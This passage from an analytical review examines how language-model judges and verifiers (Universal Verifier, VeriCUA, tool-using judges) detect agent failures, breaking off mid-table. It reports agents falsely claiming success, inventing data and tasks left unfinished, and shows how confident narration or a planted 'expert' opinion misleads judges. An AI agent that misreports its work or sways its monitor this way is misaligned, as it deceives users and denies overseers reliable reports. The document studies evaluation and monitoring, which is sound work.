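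The strongest evidence that the judges themselves performed badly comes from the condition in which they were given the task specification. A judge that has the list of expected actions can compare it with the tool calls, and should notice an unexpected cancellation even if it has never seen the policy. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still scored only about 0.53, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632. Wrong answer keys can't explain these results, because the judges had the same keys as the grading program.

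The judges may have seen less of the tool record than "whole transcript" suggests. Advani describes converting the runs to text with each tool result cut off after 300 characters. If the judges read this version, the cutoff could have removed the line in a long booking record that showed the mistake.

### Whether confident language explains the errors

Advani argues that judges treat assertive closing language as evidence of completion. If so, judges should do better when they cannot see that language. Removing the closing message raised the AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.478 to 0.554 for o3-mini, and by 0.033 for GPT-4o. It hardly changed the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B and lowered it from 0.573 to 0.551 for DeepSeek-R1. The average rose from 0.529 to 0.560, but only to 0.545 when all of the agent's text was removed.

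Chance alone could produce changes about this large. With groups of about 95 and 105 runs, an AUROC near 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.04. The error of the difference is smaller because the judge saw the same runs both times, but Advani gives no confidence intervals for it. Even if the gains are real, the judges remained close to guessing without seeing the agent's claim, so they evidently had trouble recognising the failure in the tool record.

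The AUROC is also poor at detecting whether a judge gives too much weight to claims of success. If false and real successes both end with such a claim, a judge with this bias will give both groups lower failure scores. This can leave the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The false positive rate, which is how often a judge passes failed runs, would show the bias, but Advani doesn't report it.

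A judge that trusts claims of success too much can have a lower AUROC if some successful runs end without such a claim. An airline agent that refuses a forbidden cancellation has succeeded, but its last message may well contain "I cannot". A judge that reads this as failure will rank the run below a run that falsely claims success. Advani did not sort the successful runs by their endings, so the number of such refusals is unknown.

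The main evidence for the study's explanation is a comparison of false successes with honest failures. Across the five judges and five conditions, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges usually gave honest failures the higher failure score. Advani calls the judges "systematically anti-correlated with truth" on this comparison. But both groups consist entirely of failed runs, so a perfect judge would give every run the same high failure score, for an AUROC of 0.5. A fallible but sensible judge would be surer of failure when the agent admits it, which would push the AUROC below 0.5.

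A judge should be surer of failure after an admission than after a claim of success, and how much surer depends on how often claims are true. If every successful run in the corpus ended with a claim of success, there would be 8,146 true claims and 616 false ones, so 93% of claims would be true. Someone who read only the last message would then be right to put the chance of failure at 7% after a claim and close to 100% after an admission, a gap of 0.93. Advani measured a much smaller gap between assertive and failure-admitting endings, 0.27 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge that also reads the tool record should have a smaller gap than 0.93, and ideally none for failed runs. The measured gap is compatible with judges giving claims too much weight, but a judge that often misses the mistake in the record and falls back on a usually reliable claim would be expected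 to show it too. Advani appears to have calculated the gap across the whole evaluation set, so some of the assertive runs may have succeeded, and a lower failure score for those is correct.

The range of 0.18 to 0.30 also includes the conditions in which the judges could not see the closing message, or any of the agent's text. The judges still gave honest failures the higher failure score in those conditions, so confident language cannot be the whole reason. Honest failures also differ in the tool record. An agent that gives up and hands the customer over may have changed nothing in the database, whereas one that makes the wrong change leaves a record of a successful tool call.

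A small experiment in the paper's appendix tests the explanation more directly. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite the last message to confidently report success. "I'm unable to process this refund", for example, became "Your refund has been processed and approved successfully". The tool calls stayed the same. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs whose original message had explicitly admitted failure.

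Position cannot explain these changes, because the message came last both times, and the tool record had not become more favourable. The experiment is good evidence that a false claim alone can change a judge's verdict, but it is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 24% rate runs from about 14% to 39%. Advani did not include a control in which GPT-4o reworded the message but kept the admission, so the rewording itself may have changed some verdicts. About three quarters of the verdicts did not change, even though the agent now claimed to have done something it had originally said it could not do.

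### Agents that end without a closing message

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to use simulated apps for email, music, shopping and payments. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani could identify claims of success without searching for phrases. The study used two agent designs that sometimes write "fail" and left out two that always write "success" when they finish. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, 1,425 (75.8%) reported success.

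Claims of success were much less reliable here than in τ²-bench. The two designs wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, but only 589 of those claims (29%) were true. All 454 reports of failure were correct. A judge that accepted every claim of success would be right 29% of the time here and about 93% of the time in the customer-service corpus, if every successful run there ended with such a claim.

The false-success rate was highest for Spotify (94.5%) and SimpleNote (91.9%) tasks and lowest for Amazon tasks (65.2%). It was also higher for easy tasks (88.2%) than for the hardest ones (70.1%). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 API calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. Many agents seem to have stopped early and reported that they were done.

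GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B judged 200 of these runs from the sequence of API calls. GPT-4o had the best AUROC, 0.537, when given the task description and a reminder that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.368 with only the calls to 0.289 with the task description, and to 0.274 with the reminder as well. Advani takes this as confirmation that judges fail even without confident prose to mislead them.

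The test can't confirm that, because it contains no successful runs, only 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The judges had to say whether the agent completed its task, so the correct answer is always "no". A judge that answered "no" with full confidence on all 200 runs would have an AUROC of 0.5, slightly below GPT-4o's best result. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low AUROC means that it rated honest failures as more clearly failed than false successes. That is reasonable if, as Advani found, the agents in the honest failures often repeated an order or started again after reporting.

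Advani suggests that the judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion. But on the easiest tasks the honest failures had the longer sequences, so a judge like that would have rated them as more complete and scored above 0.5. The explanation might fit the hardest tasks, where the false successes were longer (51 calls against 34). The AppWorld results are therefore good evidence that agents of a different kind also report success falsely, but weak evidence about whether judges believe those reports.

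### A simple classifier as an alternative

Advani also trained three detectors to recognise false successes from the words in the transcript. Two use TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word or pair of words occurs in it and gives less weight to words that are common across transcripts. One of these is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other is XGBoost, which combines 300 small decision trees. The third detector, DeBERTa, is a neural language model with 184 million parameters. On τ²-bench, the detectors' AUROC depended heavily on how the test runs differed from the training runs.

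| Test runs | Logistic regression | XGBoost | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| From a model not used in training | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| From tasks not used in training | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| From the other domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

These figures are far higher than the judges', but the labels make the task easier. Advani counted a run as a false success only if its last message contained a phrase from the first set and none from the second. The successful runs did not go through this filter. A program can therefore do well by learning the filter, without recognising anything about failure. For example, a polite goodbye or an "I cannot" in the last message means that the run isn't in the false-success group. The features XGBoost relied on most include "has been", "successfully", "refund of" and "i cannot", all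 of which appear in the phrase sets.

Advani anticipated this objection and trained a detector on the transcript without its closing message. It reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one trained on the closing message alone. This suggests that failure is almost as visible in the rest of the transcript as in the closing message. But Advani does not state how the test runs were chosen for this comparison. Both scores are close to those from a random split, in which the same tasks appear in training and testing. The corpus has about 35 runs per task, so a detector can learn that runs mentioning a particular order number usually fail. It would then do well without the closing message, even if it had found no general sign of false success. Repeating the comparison on tasks not used in training would be more informative.

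Suppose a company has enough staff to check 10% of its runs. According to Advani, the 10% that XGBoost ranks as most suspicious contain 72% of the false successes, while the 10% chosen by the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it isn't shown the closing message, contain 13%. XGBoost also takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for the judge.

The detector's 72% and the judge's 13% come from sets of runs with different proportions of false successes. These proportions can be calculated from each method's precision, the share of flagged runs that really are false successes. Both methods flagged 10% of runs. Half of the detector's flagged runs were false successes, so it correctly flagged 5% of all runs. Since this was 72% of the false successes, they made up 0.05 ÷ 0.72, or about 7%, of the runs. The judge's precision was 58%, which gives 0.058 ÷ 0.13, or about 45%.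 Even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs could find at most 22% of the false successes in the second set, while a perfect detector could find all of them in the first.

Correcting for this helps the judge very little. Its figures imply that it flagged 13% of the false successes and about 7.6% of the real successes. If 7% of runs were false successes, the judge would find about 16% of them before reaching the 10% limit, and the detector would still find more than four times as many.

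Second, the detector's 72% in this comparison is likely to be too high for a company whose customers bring new problems. Joining the detector's three published operating points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91. That is close to its result on randomly selected runs and well above the 0.825 it achieved on new tasks, so it had probably seen other runs of the same tasks during training.

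Even if its reported accuracy is taken at face value, the detector produces many false alarms. In 10,000 runs that include 700 false successes, it would flag 1,000 runs, about 500 of them wrongly, and miss about 200 false successes. Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs people should check. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, make the same recommendation for a detector that instead uses the agent's internal states. They also found that much of the reported success in detecting failed runs comes from simple patterns, such as failed runs being longer.

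Moving a detector to a new domain requires new labelled examples. The logistic regression's AUROC between the airline and retail domains rose from 0.693 to 0.788 when Advani added 50 false successes and 50 honest failures from the new domain, and to 0.827 with 100 of each. XGBoost's AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.538 with the same additions. A detector trained on 2024 models reached only 0.73 on the newer ones.

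In the rewriting experiment, GPT-4o replaced the admissions of failure in 50 runs with claims of success. This made the runs false successes, so a good detector should have flagged them. XGBoost flagged 10 and missed the other 40. Advani counts the 10 as errors caused by the rewriting, but they are correct under the study's own definition.

### Newer judges

The judges in Advani's study date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated its comparison of prompt conditions with the models of late 2026. Li (2026) tested newer judges on related material in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, giving GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 older τ-bench runs from 155 tasks. These judges saw the company policy as well as the conversation and tool results. All four judges' error rates depended on which agent had produced the run, even among runs with the same task and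 outcome. One judge preferred the agent that scored nine points lower on the benchmark, because the judge penalised a procedural habit that the grading ignores, so this error concerned how the agent worked rather than what it claimed.

Li also ran a randomised test of the agent's final message, using coding tasks instead of customer service. The judges saw a reported software fault and an agent's proposed fix, with or without the agent's final message. If the agent's claims mislead judges, the judges should accept more failed fixes when they see the message. GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no such increase across 21 agents and 100 tasks (adjusted p = 1.0 for each).

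This is better evidence about newer judges than anything in Advani's study, because the fix stayed the same while the message varied. It may not carry over to customer service, because an agent that submits a fix already implies that it works, so a message repeating this may add little. The judges were also lenient without the message. In Li's main test, where they saw only the fault and the fix, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66% of a typical agent's failed fixes, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%.

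Im's study used τ²-bench, and people labelled 120 runs. In 11 of them, the agent had made a forbidden change. The main judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on its prompt, and a stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. A rule that checked only whether a change occurred when the task called for one, and not otherwise, also caught all 11, but it needs an answer key for every task, which a working customer-service desk does not have.

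The lamp run should be easier for a judge than these cases, because the tool record directly contradicts the agent's claim. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its judge generally caught agents whose tool calls did not support their claims of success. In one run, an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. The judge marked the corresponding requirement as unmet.

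## Web and computer-use agents whose own account misleads the judge

Agents that operate browsers and desktop programs leave screenshots or text versions of the pages they visited, so a judge can often compare an agent's account of a run with what was on the screen. Many judges accept the account even when the screen contradicts it. Two verifiers from 2026 make this error less often because they look for evidence that each requirement was met. But even a judge with access to the evidence may find the right answer and then abandon it for someone else's opinion.

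### Expert reviews of 1,302 web runs

Lù and colleagues ran agents built on four models on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from online shopping to office work in business software. Six experts decided whether each of the 1,302 resulting trajectories had succeeded. Two experts reviewed each trajectory in a subset, and they agreed 89.3% of the time. The researchers then compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 judges, all using models from 2024 or early 2025.

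The judges' precision, the share of runs they passed that had succeeded, ranged from 52.5% to 69.8%. The best judge was GPT-4o, which was given the agent's actions, its reasoning and a text version of the final page. It passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but about 30% of the runs it passed had failed. The benchmarks' checking scripts had a higher precision, 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One script checked for the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

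Precision depends on the share of runs that succeed, so it is not the same as the false positive rate. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) count 356 successes among the 1,302 runs, or 27%. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include 273 successes, and the GPT-4o judge would pass 227 of them. Its precision is 69.8%, so it would pass about 325 runs in all, including 98 of the 727 failures, for a false positive rate of about 13%. The same calculation gives 28% for the judge with the lowest precision.

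The experts may have been lenient. A reviewer working with Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts had marked as successes and concluded that 8 had failed. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. If this reviewer is right, the judges' precision was even lower than reported, though this was one person's reading of a small sample.

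In one of the errors that Lù and colleagues describe, the judge repeated the agent's false claim. A user asked for a search filter that would include a particular ID. The agent tried several times to apply the filter and failed each time, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The GPT-4o judge passed the run, writing that the agent had "successfully" applied the filter. The judge also had the agent's actions, so it could have seen the repeated attempts. The false claim was in the agent's reasoning, which shows that an agent can mislead a judge this way without a closing message.

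Other errors had different causes. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent added it to the cart and reported only that it had found the cereal, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, an agent found a travel time and then reported that the task was impossible, and the judge passed the run anyway. A judge that repeated the agent's account would have correctly failed that run. Lù and colleagues do not count how often each kind of error occurred, so the share caused by trusting the agent is unknown.

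An experiment that varied what the judge could see suggests that the agent's account had a large influence. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% when it saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, 64.5% when it also saw a screenshot of the final page, and 61.5% when it saw a text version of the page instead of the screenshot. The model was therefore nearly as precise without any independent view of the result. It may have relied on the agent's account, or it may have been too weak to use the page.

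The errors also changed comparisons between agents. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's. The GPT-4o judge passed 50.0% and 52.6%, respectively, which reversed the ranking.

### Warnings and stricter judges

In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of nine judges and 800 web trajectories, changing only an agent's narration while keeping its actions and screenshots fixed sharply raised the share of failed runs that judges passed. The study also tested several defences.

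The simplest defence was to warn the judge in its prompt not to trust the agent's reasoning and to rely on the user's goal, the actions and the screenshots. This cut the increase in false positives from 27 percentage points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. For Pixtral 12B, a smaller model, the increase fell only from 36 to 32. Giving the judge a list of key points to check had less consistent effects. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer reduced the increase by about two fifths.

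Stronger defences reduce recall by 10 to 20 points. Removing the agent's reasoning altogether lowered o4-mini's recall of real successes by about 13 points, even among runs with unaltered narration.

A loss of recall matters because a judge can reduce its false positives just by becoming stricter. Suppose a judge gives every run a score between 0 and 1. Of 100 successful runs, 85 score above 0.5 and 68 score above 0.7. Of 100 failed runs, 40 score above 0.5 and 20 score above 0.7. Raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the false positive rate from 40% to 20%, but it also lowers recall from 85% to 68%. The judge is no better at telling success from failure, because its scores haven't changed.

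*Gaming the Judge* suggests that its defences work largely in this way. The loss of recall fits that explanation but does not prove it, since a defence could improve the scores and raise the pass mark at the same time. Comparing false positive rates at the same recall would be a better test. Removing the reasoning may even make a judge worse at telling success from failure, because the reasoning often explains what an action was for. A click on a numbered page element means little without it, and many of the judges had lower F1 scores when the reasoning was removed. Advani's customer-service judges also stayed close to chance without the agent's text.

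### How the Universal Verifier reads a run

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier to check agents' claims against screenshots. They compared it with two earlier judges of web agents, WebJudge and the one from WebVoyager, which see different parts of the trajectory.

| | WebVoyager's judge | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 |
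| Criteria | None written in advance | Key points from the task | Scored rubric for each task |
| Screenshots | All, or the last 30 or so of a long run | Those most relevant to the task | Those most relevant to each criterion |
| Full list of actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's final answer | Yes | No | Yes |

WebVoyager's judge receives the agent's final answer but not the actions that led to it. WebJudge omits the answer because it might be false. Leaving it out keeps a false answer from misleading the judge, but it also hides the result when the user asked for information. The Universal Verifier includes the answer and checks it.

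One of the paper's examples illustrates the verifier's procedure. A user asks the agent to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the run. Here it has three criteria: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent has permission to go.
2. The verifier scores the rubric once using only the agent's text and actions.
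3. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion, from 0 to 10. One screenshot near the middle of the run scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase. The last one scored 0 and 10.
4. For each criterion it keeps the few most relevant screenshots and extracts the evidence in them. If two are equally relevant, it prefers the later one.
5. It scores the rubric again with this evidence, and the screenshots override the agent's claims. The agent in the example lost a point because it had written the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
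6. It looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the cart, and then decides separately whether the user's goal was achieved.

Writing the rubric is a separate first step because an earlier version, which wrote and scored the rubric together, tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. Scoring twice helps expose invented claims, since a claim that looks fine in the agent's text may have no support on the screen. Preferring later screenshots is reasonable because they usually show a more current state of the page.

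Other rules keep an agent from losing points twice for the same mistake, or for omitting things nobody asked for. One task asked which member of two boy bands had the longest surname, and what that person's net worth was. The agent lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth correctly. An earlier rubric for a task about concerts required ticket prices and web links that the user never requested, and a run that failed under it passed under the improved version.

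The verifier reports two results. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned ÷ points available,

counting only criteria that apply. One user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, if there was one. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights existed and 1 of 4 for the seat price, so its score was 10/13, or 0.77. If no direct flight had existed, the last criterion would have dropped out and the score would have been 9/9. Rosset and colleagues treat 0.8 or more as a process success.

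The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that hits a login wall and reports it clearly can fail on outcome but still get a perfect process score. If it claims to have finished instead, it loses process points too. Using both scores can distinguish an honest failure from a false success, which a single pass-or-fail result cannot do.

### How often it is right

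Rosset and colleagues tested the judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small model that operates web browsers. Their own experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table uses these human labels to show how many failed runs and how many successful runs each judge passed.

| Judge | Model | Failures passed, own set | Successes passed, own set | Failures passed, Browserbase | Successes passed, Browserbase |
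|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 28% | 82% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 26% | 71% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% |

The researchers describe this as a fall in the false positive rate from over 30% to between 1% and 8%, although WebJudge's rate on their own set was only 22%. For new runs, 8% is probably a better estimate than 1%, because the researchers used their own set while developing the verifier.

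Added strictness cannot explain the improvement, because the Universal Verifier passed far fewer failures than WebJudge while recognising a similar share of successes. On the researchers' own set, the verifier recognised 68% of successes and passed 1% of failures, compared with 67% and 22% for the original WebJudge. On the Browserbase runs, the verifier recognised 69% of successes and passed 8% of failures, compared with 71% and 26% for WebJudge with GPT-5.2.

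The newer model also made a large difference. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge cut its false positive rate on the first set from 45% to 10%, but lowered recall by 20 points. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of the failures in that set. With o4-mini, it passed 15% and had better recall than WebJudge with the same model. The procedure therefore helps weaker models, but the near-zero rate also required a strong one.

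Leaving out the agent's final answer seems to have made little difference to false positives. WebVoyager's judge saw the answer and WebJudge did not, but when both used GPT-5.2, their false positive rates differed by only two or three points on each set. The two judges also see different actions and screenshots, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer. But the verifier with the lowest rate saw the answer too, so a judge can see an agent's claim and still resist it.

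Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. On the Browserbase runs, its Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between pairs of annotators. But the annotators gave these labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. On the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was only 0.39, while the kappa between annotators was 0.57. The raw agreement was almost the same, 79% and 80%, but the verifier marked most runs as failures, so more of its agreement could have come from chance.

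Annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments after seeing the verdict, 31 of them from success to failure in line with the verifier. Some of these changes were real corrections. One annotator had credited an agent for listing the services at several UPS locations, then rechecked the screenshots and found that none showed those services. Other annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation, and the study's design cannot distinguish correction from deference. The verifier's false positive rate was low either way, at 5% against the earlier labels, but the verifier also marked as failures 62% of the runs that people had passed in those labels.

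### Checking the machine itself

Screenshots don't always show whether a run succeeded. For example, a document can look right on the screen even though the agent never saved it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a verifier inspect the phone or computer after the agent stops. The verifier can take new screenshots, read files and query databases, but it cannot change anything.

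The verifier first finds out which programs and data are on the machine, then writes a list of requirements. It looks for evidence on each requirement, choosing each check based on what is still unresolved. A program labels each piece of evidence by its source. A file, a database record or a screenshot taken after an action counts as attested evidence, while the agent's completion message is only asserted evidence. The verifier may use that message to decide where to look, but the message cannot by itself show that the agent met a requirement.

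Fixed rules then turn the findings into a verdict. On a live machine, one attested reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, but two separate checks must agree to refute it. The run passes if the verifier confirms every mandatory requirement and fails if it refutes any. Otherwise the verifier abstains. In the lamp run, such a verifier could query the payment record and find no refund, whatever the agent had told the customer.

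In one real case, an agent was asked to record a single video on an Android phone. It recorded three and reported that it had finished. A judge that saw the final screenshot passed the run, as did a checking script that a model had written for the task. VeriCUA read the phone's media store, found the extra clips and failed the run. The case illustrates the method but is not a hard test of it, because VeriCUA's prompt happens to use "take one video" as an example of a count that must be exact.

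Sun and colleagues compared these three approaches on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), using Gemini 3 Flash throughout. Each cell shows the false positive rate, then recall. Abstentions count as failures.

| Tasks | Judge with final screenshot | Generated script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% / 69.7% | 16.9% / 84.8% | 7.7% / 87.9% |
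| OSWorld | 27.9% / 75.0% | 25.9% / 78.1% | 13.9% / 71.3% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% / 60.0% | 21.7% / 72.5% | 5.4% / 60.0% |

On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA and the screenshot judge had the same recall, but VeriCUA passed about a fifth as many failures. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA was better on both measures. On OSWorld, it had half as many false positives as the screenshot judge, but its recall was a few points lower. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were real successes that the benchmark's script had wrongly marked as failures. Such errors could inflate the other judges' false-positive rates too.

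The screenshot judge received only the instruction and the final image, so its mistakes cannot come from believing the agent. The comparison therefore measures the value of better evidence, not how much judges overweight the agent's claims. VeriCUA passed about 20% of failed runs in which the agent claimed success, compared with 5% to 14% of all failed runs. Runs that end in a false claim probably also look more finished than those in which the agent gives up.

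Reading stored data mostly helped VeriCUA recognise successes. On AndroidWorld, a version that could only see the screen limited false positives by abstaining when it was unsure. It reached a decision on 45% of runs, with a recall of 57.6%. Adding access to files and databases raised these figures to 82% and 87.9%, while the number of false positives stayed at three.

VeriCUA's advantage is smaller when only a recording of the run remains. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best of the three other judges in the main comparison. A single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time on the same runs.

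### When a judge with tools defers to an opinion

VeriCUA's rules prevent it from counting an opinion as evidence. Most judges with tools have no such rules, and Brown and colleagues found that these judges often defer to a false opinion even after checking the facts. Their study covered file and database tasks, web research, terminal work and software repairs, with a reliable answer for every run.

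The researchers had each judge assess a run three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this after telling the judge, in a sentence added to its instructions, that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. The judge could still inspect the environment. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The table's last column pools all the runs, so software repairs, which make up about half of them, count the most.

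| Judge | Database | Files | Web research | Terminal | Software repairs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 11% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the opinion, at 76.3%, and the least accurate when the opinion was always wrong, at 47.0%, so an inability to judge the runs cannot explain its low resistance to the opinion. A hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run had a smaller effect, overturning 11% of correct verdicts on average.

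In most of their new errors, the Claude judges found the right answer but then deferred to the expert's opinion. A panel of three models compared the runs with and without the opinion and attributed 75% of Opus 4.7's new errors and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's to this pattern. In one example, the judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database and called the evidence clear, but then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and marked the run as failed. The two open-weight models more often invented a reason to agree or stopped checking too early.

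An agent's own claim of success differs from this opinion in two ways, and both suggest that it would have less effect. In four of the five kinds of task, false opinions that a run had succeeded overturned fewer correct verdicts than false opinions that it had failed (14% against 53% on web research, for example). Software repairs were the exception, at 36% and 21%. The supposed source also mattered in a related test, in which Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 that a run contained particular errors and measured how many more errors it then reported. The effect was about twice as large when the statement was attributed to a domain expert as when it was attributed to an earlier language model judge. They did not test a statement from the agent under review.

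The best simple defence was one sentence telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With Sonnet 4.6, this reduced the share of correct verdicts that became wrong from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a correct opinion fixed from 30% to 12%. Harmful changes fell by a somewhat larger proportion, so the instruction did slightly more than make the judge ignore the opinion. Making the judge cite evidence for every requirement lowered the rate of harmful changes only to 16%.

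A false opinion can also change which evidence the judge collects. In one database task, an agent had to analyse the salaries of about 240,000 current employees, but created a table of 12 invented employees and analysed that instead. A judge given no opinion counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. A judge that had read an opinion saying the agent met every requirement saw the same list of tables, but counted only the agent's 12 rows and rated the work 95% complete. Rules like VeriCUA's could stop a judge from overriding its own findings, as one did with the 200 customer records, but they would help less here because the judge never ran the query that would have revealed the failure.

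## The same transcripts judged with different views and instructions

A judge can miss a failure because its view leaves out the evidence or because its instructions direct its attention elsewhere. Comparisons between judges usually change both. The Universal Verifier, for example, receives different screenshots than WebJudge does and follows a different procedure. Mohammadi varied the view and the instructions separately, using customer-support runs with faults inserted by a program, so the correct verdict on every run was known.

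### Faults with a clean counterpart

In a correct run, a script identifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy for the item and checks eligibility. It then refunds the authorised amount or hands the case to a person, and replies to the customer. A second program creates a faulty run by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the altered tool calls, so the tool results stay realistic. The desk will pay a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, so a run can break the rules and still end with the right refund.

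There are 50 faulty runs of each kind, and 100 correct ones.

| Fault | Change to the correct run | Reply changes? | Right refund or handover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | Yes |
| Invented code | Requests the policy for a product code that does not exist | No | Yes |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | No | Only if a full refund was due |
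| Wrong amount | Checks eligibility, then refunds too much | No | No |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or handing over | Yes, to a promise to get back to the customer | No |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Yes | Yes |

Wrong tools, invented codes, skipped checks and wrong amounts leave the reply identical to the one in the correct run, so a judge that sees only the request and the reply cannot tell the two apart. Mohammadi included these cases as a control with a known answer and scored every judge by its paired discrimination:

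paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct counterparts flagged.

Suppose a judge flags 40 of 50 faulty runs and 30 of the 50 correct runs paired with them. Its recall for faults is 80%, but its paired discrimination is only +0.20. A judge that flags every faulty run and no correct one scores +1.

### A reply-only judge that distrusted correct replies

Most of the results come from Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024. In August 2026 Mohammadi showed it only the request and the reply and asked whether the reply was a correct and complete resolution. The prompt warned that being unable to see the steps was no evidence of a failure, and told the judge not to report a fault just because it couldn't verify a step. The judge still flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.330. (A false alarm is the opposite error to a false positive.)

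All the false alarms were in cases where a refund had been paid, either during the run or before it. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds reduced by a restocking fee and 10 of 16 cases where the customer had been refunded earlier. It flagged none of the 50 cases that the agent handed over because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. A reply that reports a completed refund therefore does not guarantee that a judge will pass the run. Mohammadi gives no reason for this pattern, but the prompt cast the model as an auditor and listed six kinds of failure, which may have made it more likely to flag correct runs.

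These false alarms made the judge look much better at finding faults than it was. It flagged 76% of the runs with a wrong refund amount and the same share of their correct counterparts, although nothing it could see revealed the amount actually paid. Its recall on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged ranged from 34% to 76%. After an update to the software that runs the model, with the same model and prompt, that range fell to 20% to 26%. Its paired discrimination was zero both times. If 5% of a company's runs were faulty, only about 9% of the runs flagged by the August version would contain a fault.

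### Four combinations of view and instruction

In October Mohammadi tested the same model in four configurations. The judge received either the reply alone or the reply with every step, and was prompted either to judge the reply or to check each step against the procedure. Mohammadi published predictions and chose five comparisons before running the test. Mohammadi also added the 41 correct counterparts missing from the August set. The last three columns of the table give paired discrimination.

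| View | Instruction | Correct runs flagged | Reply unchanged (200 faults) | Early stop (50) | Invented promise (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.78 | +0.14 |
| Reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.80 | +0.18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.94 | +0.26 |
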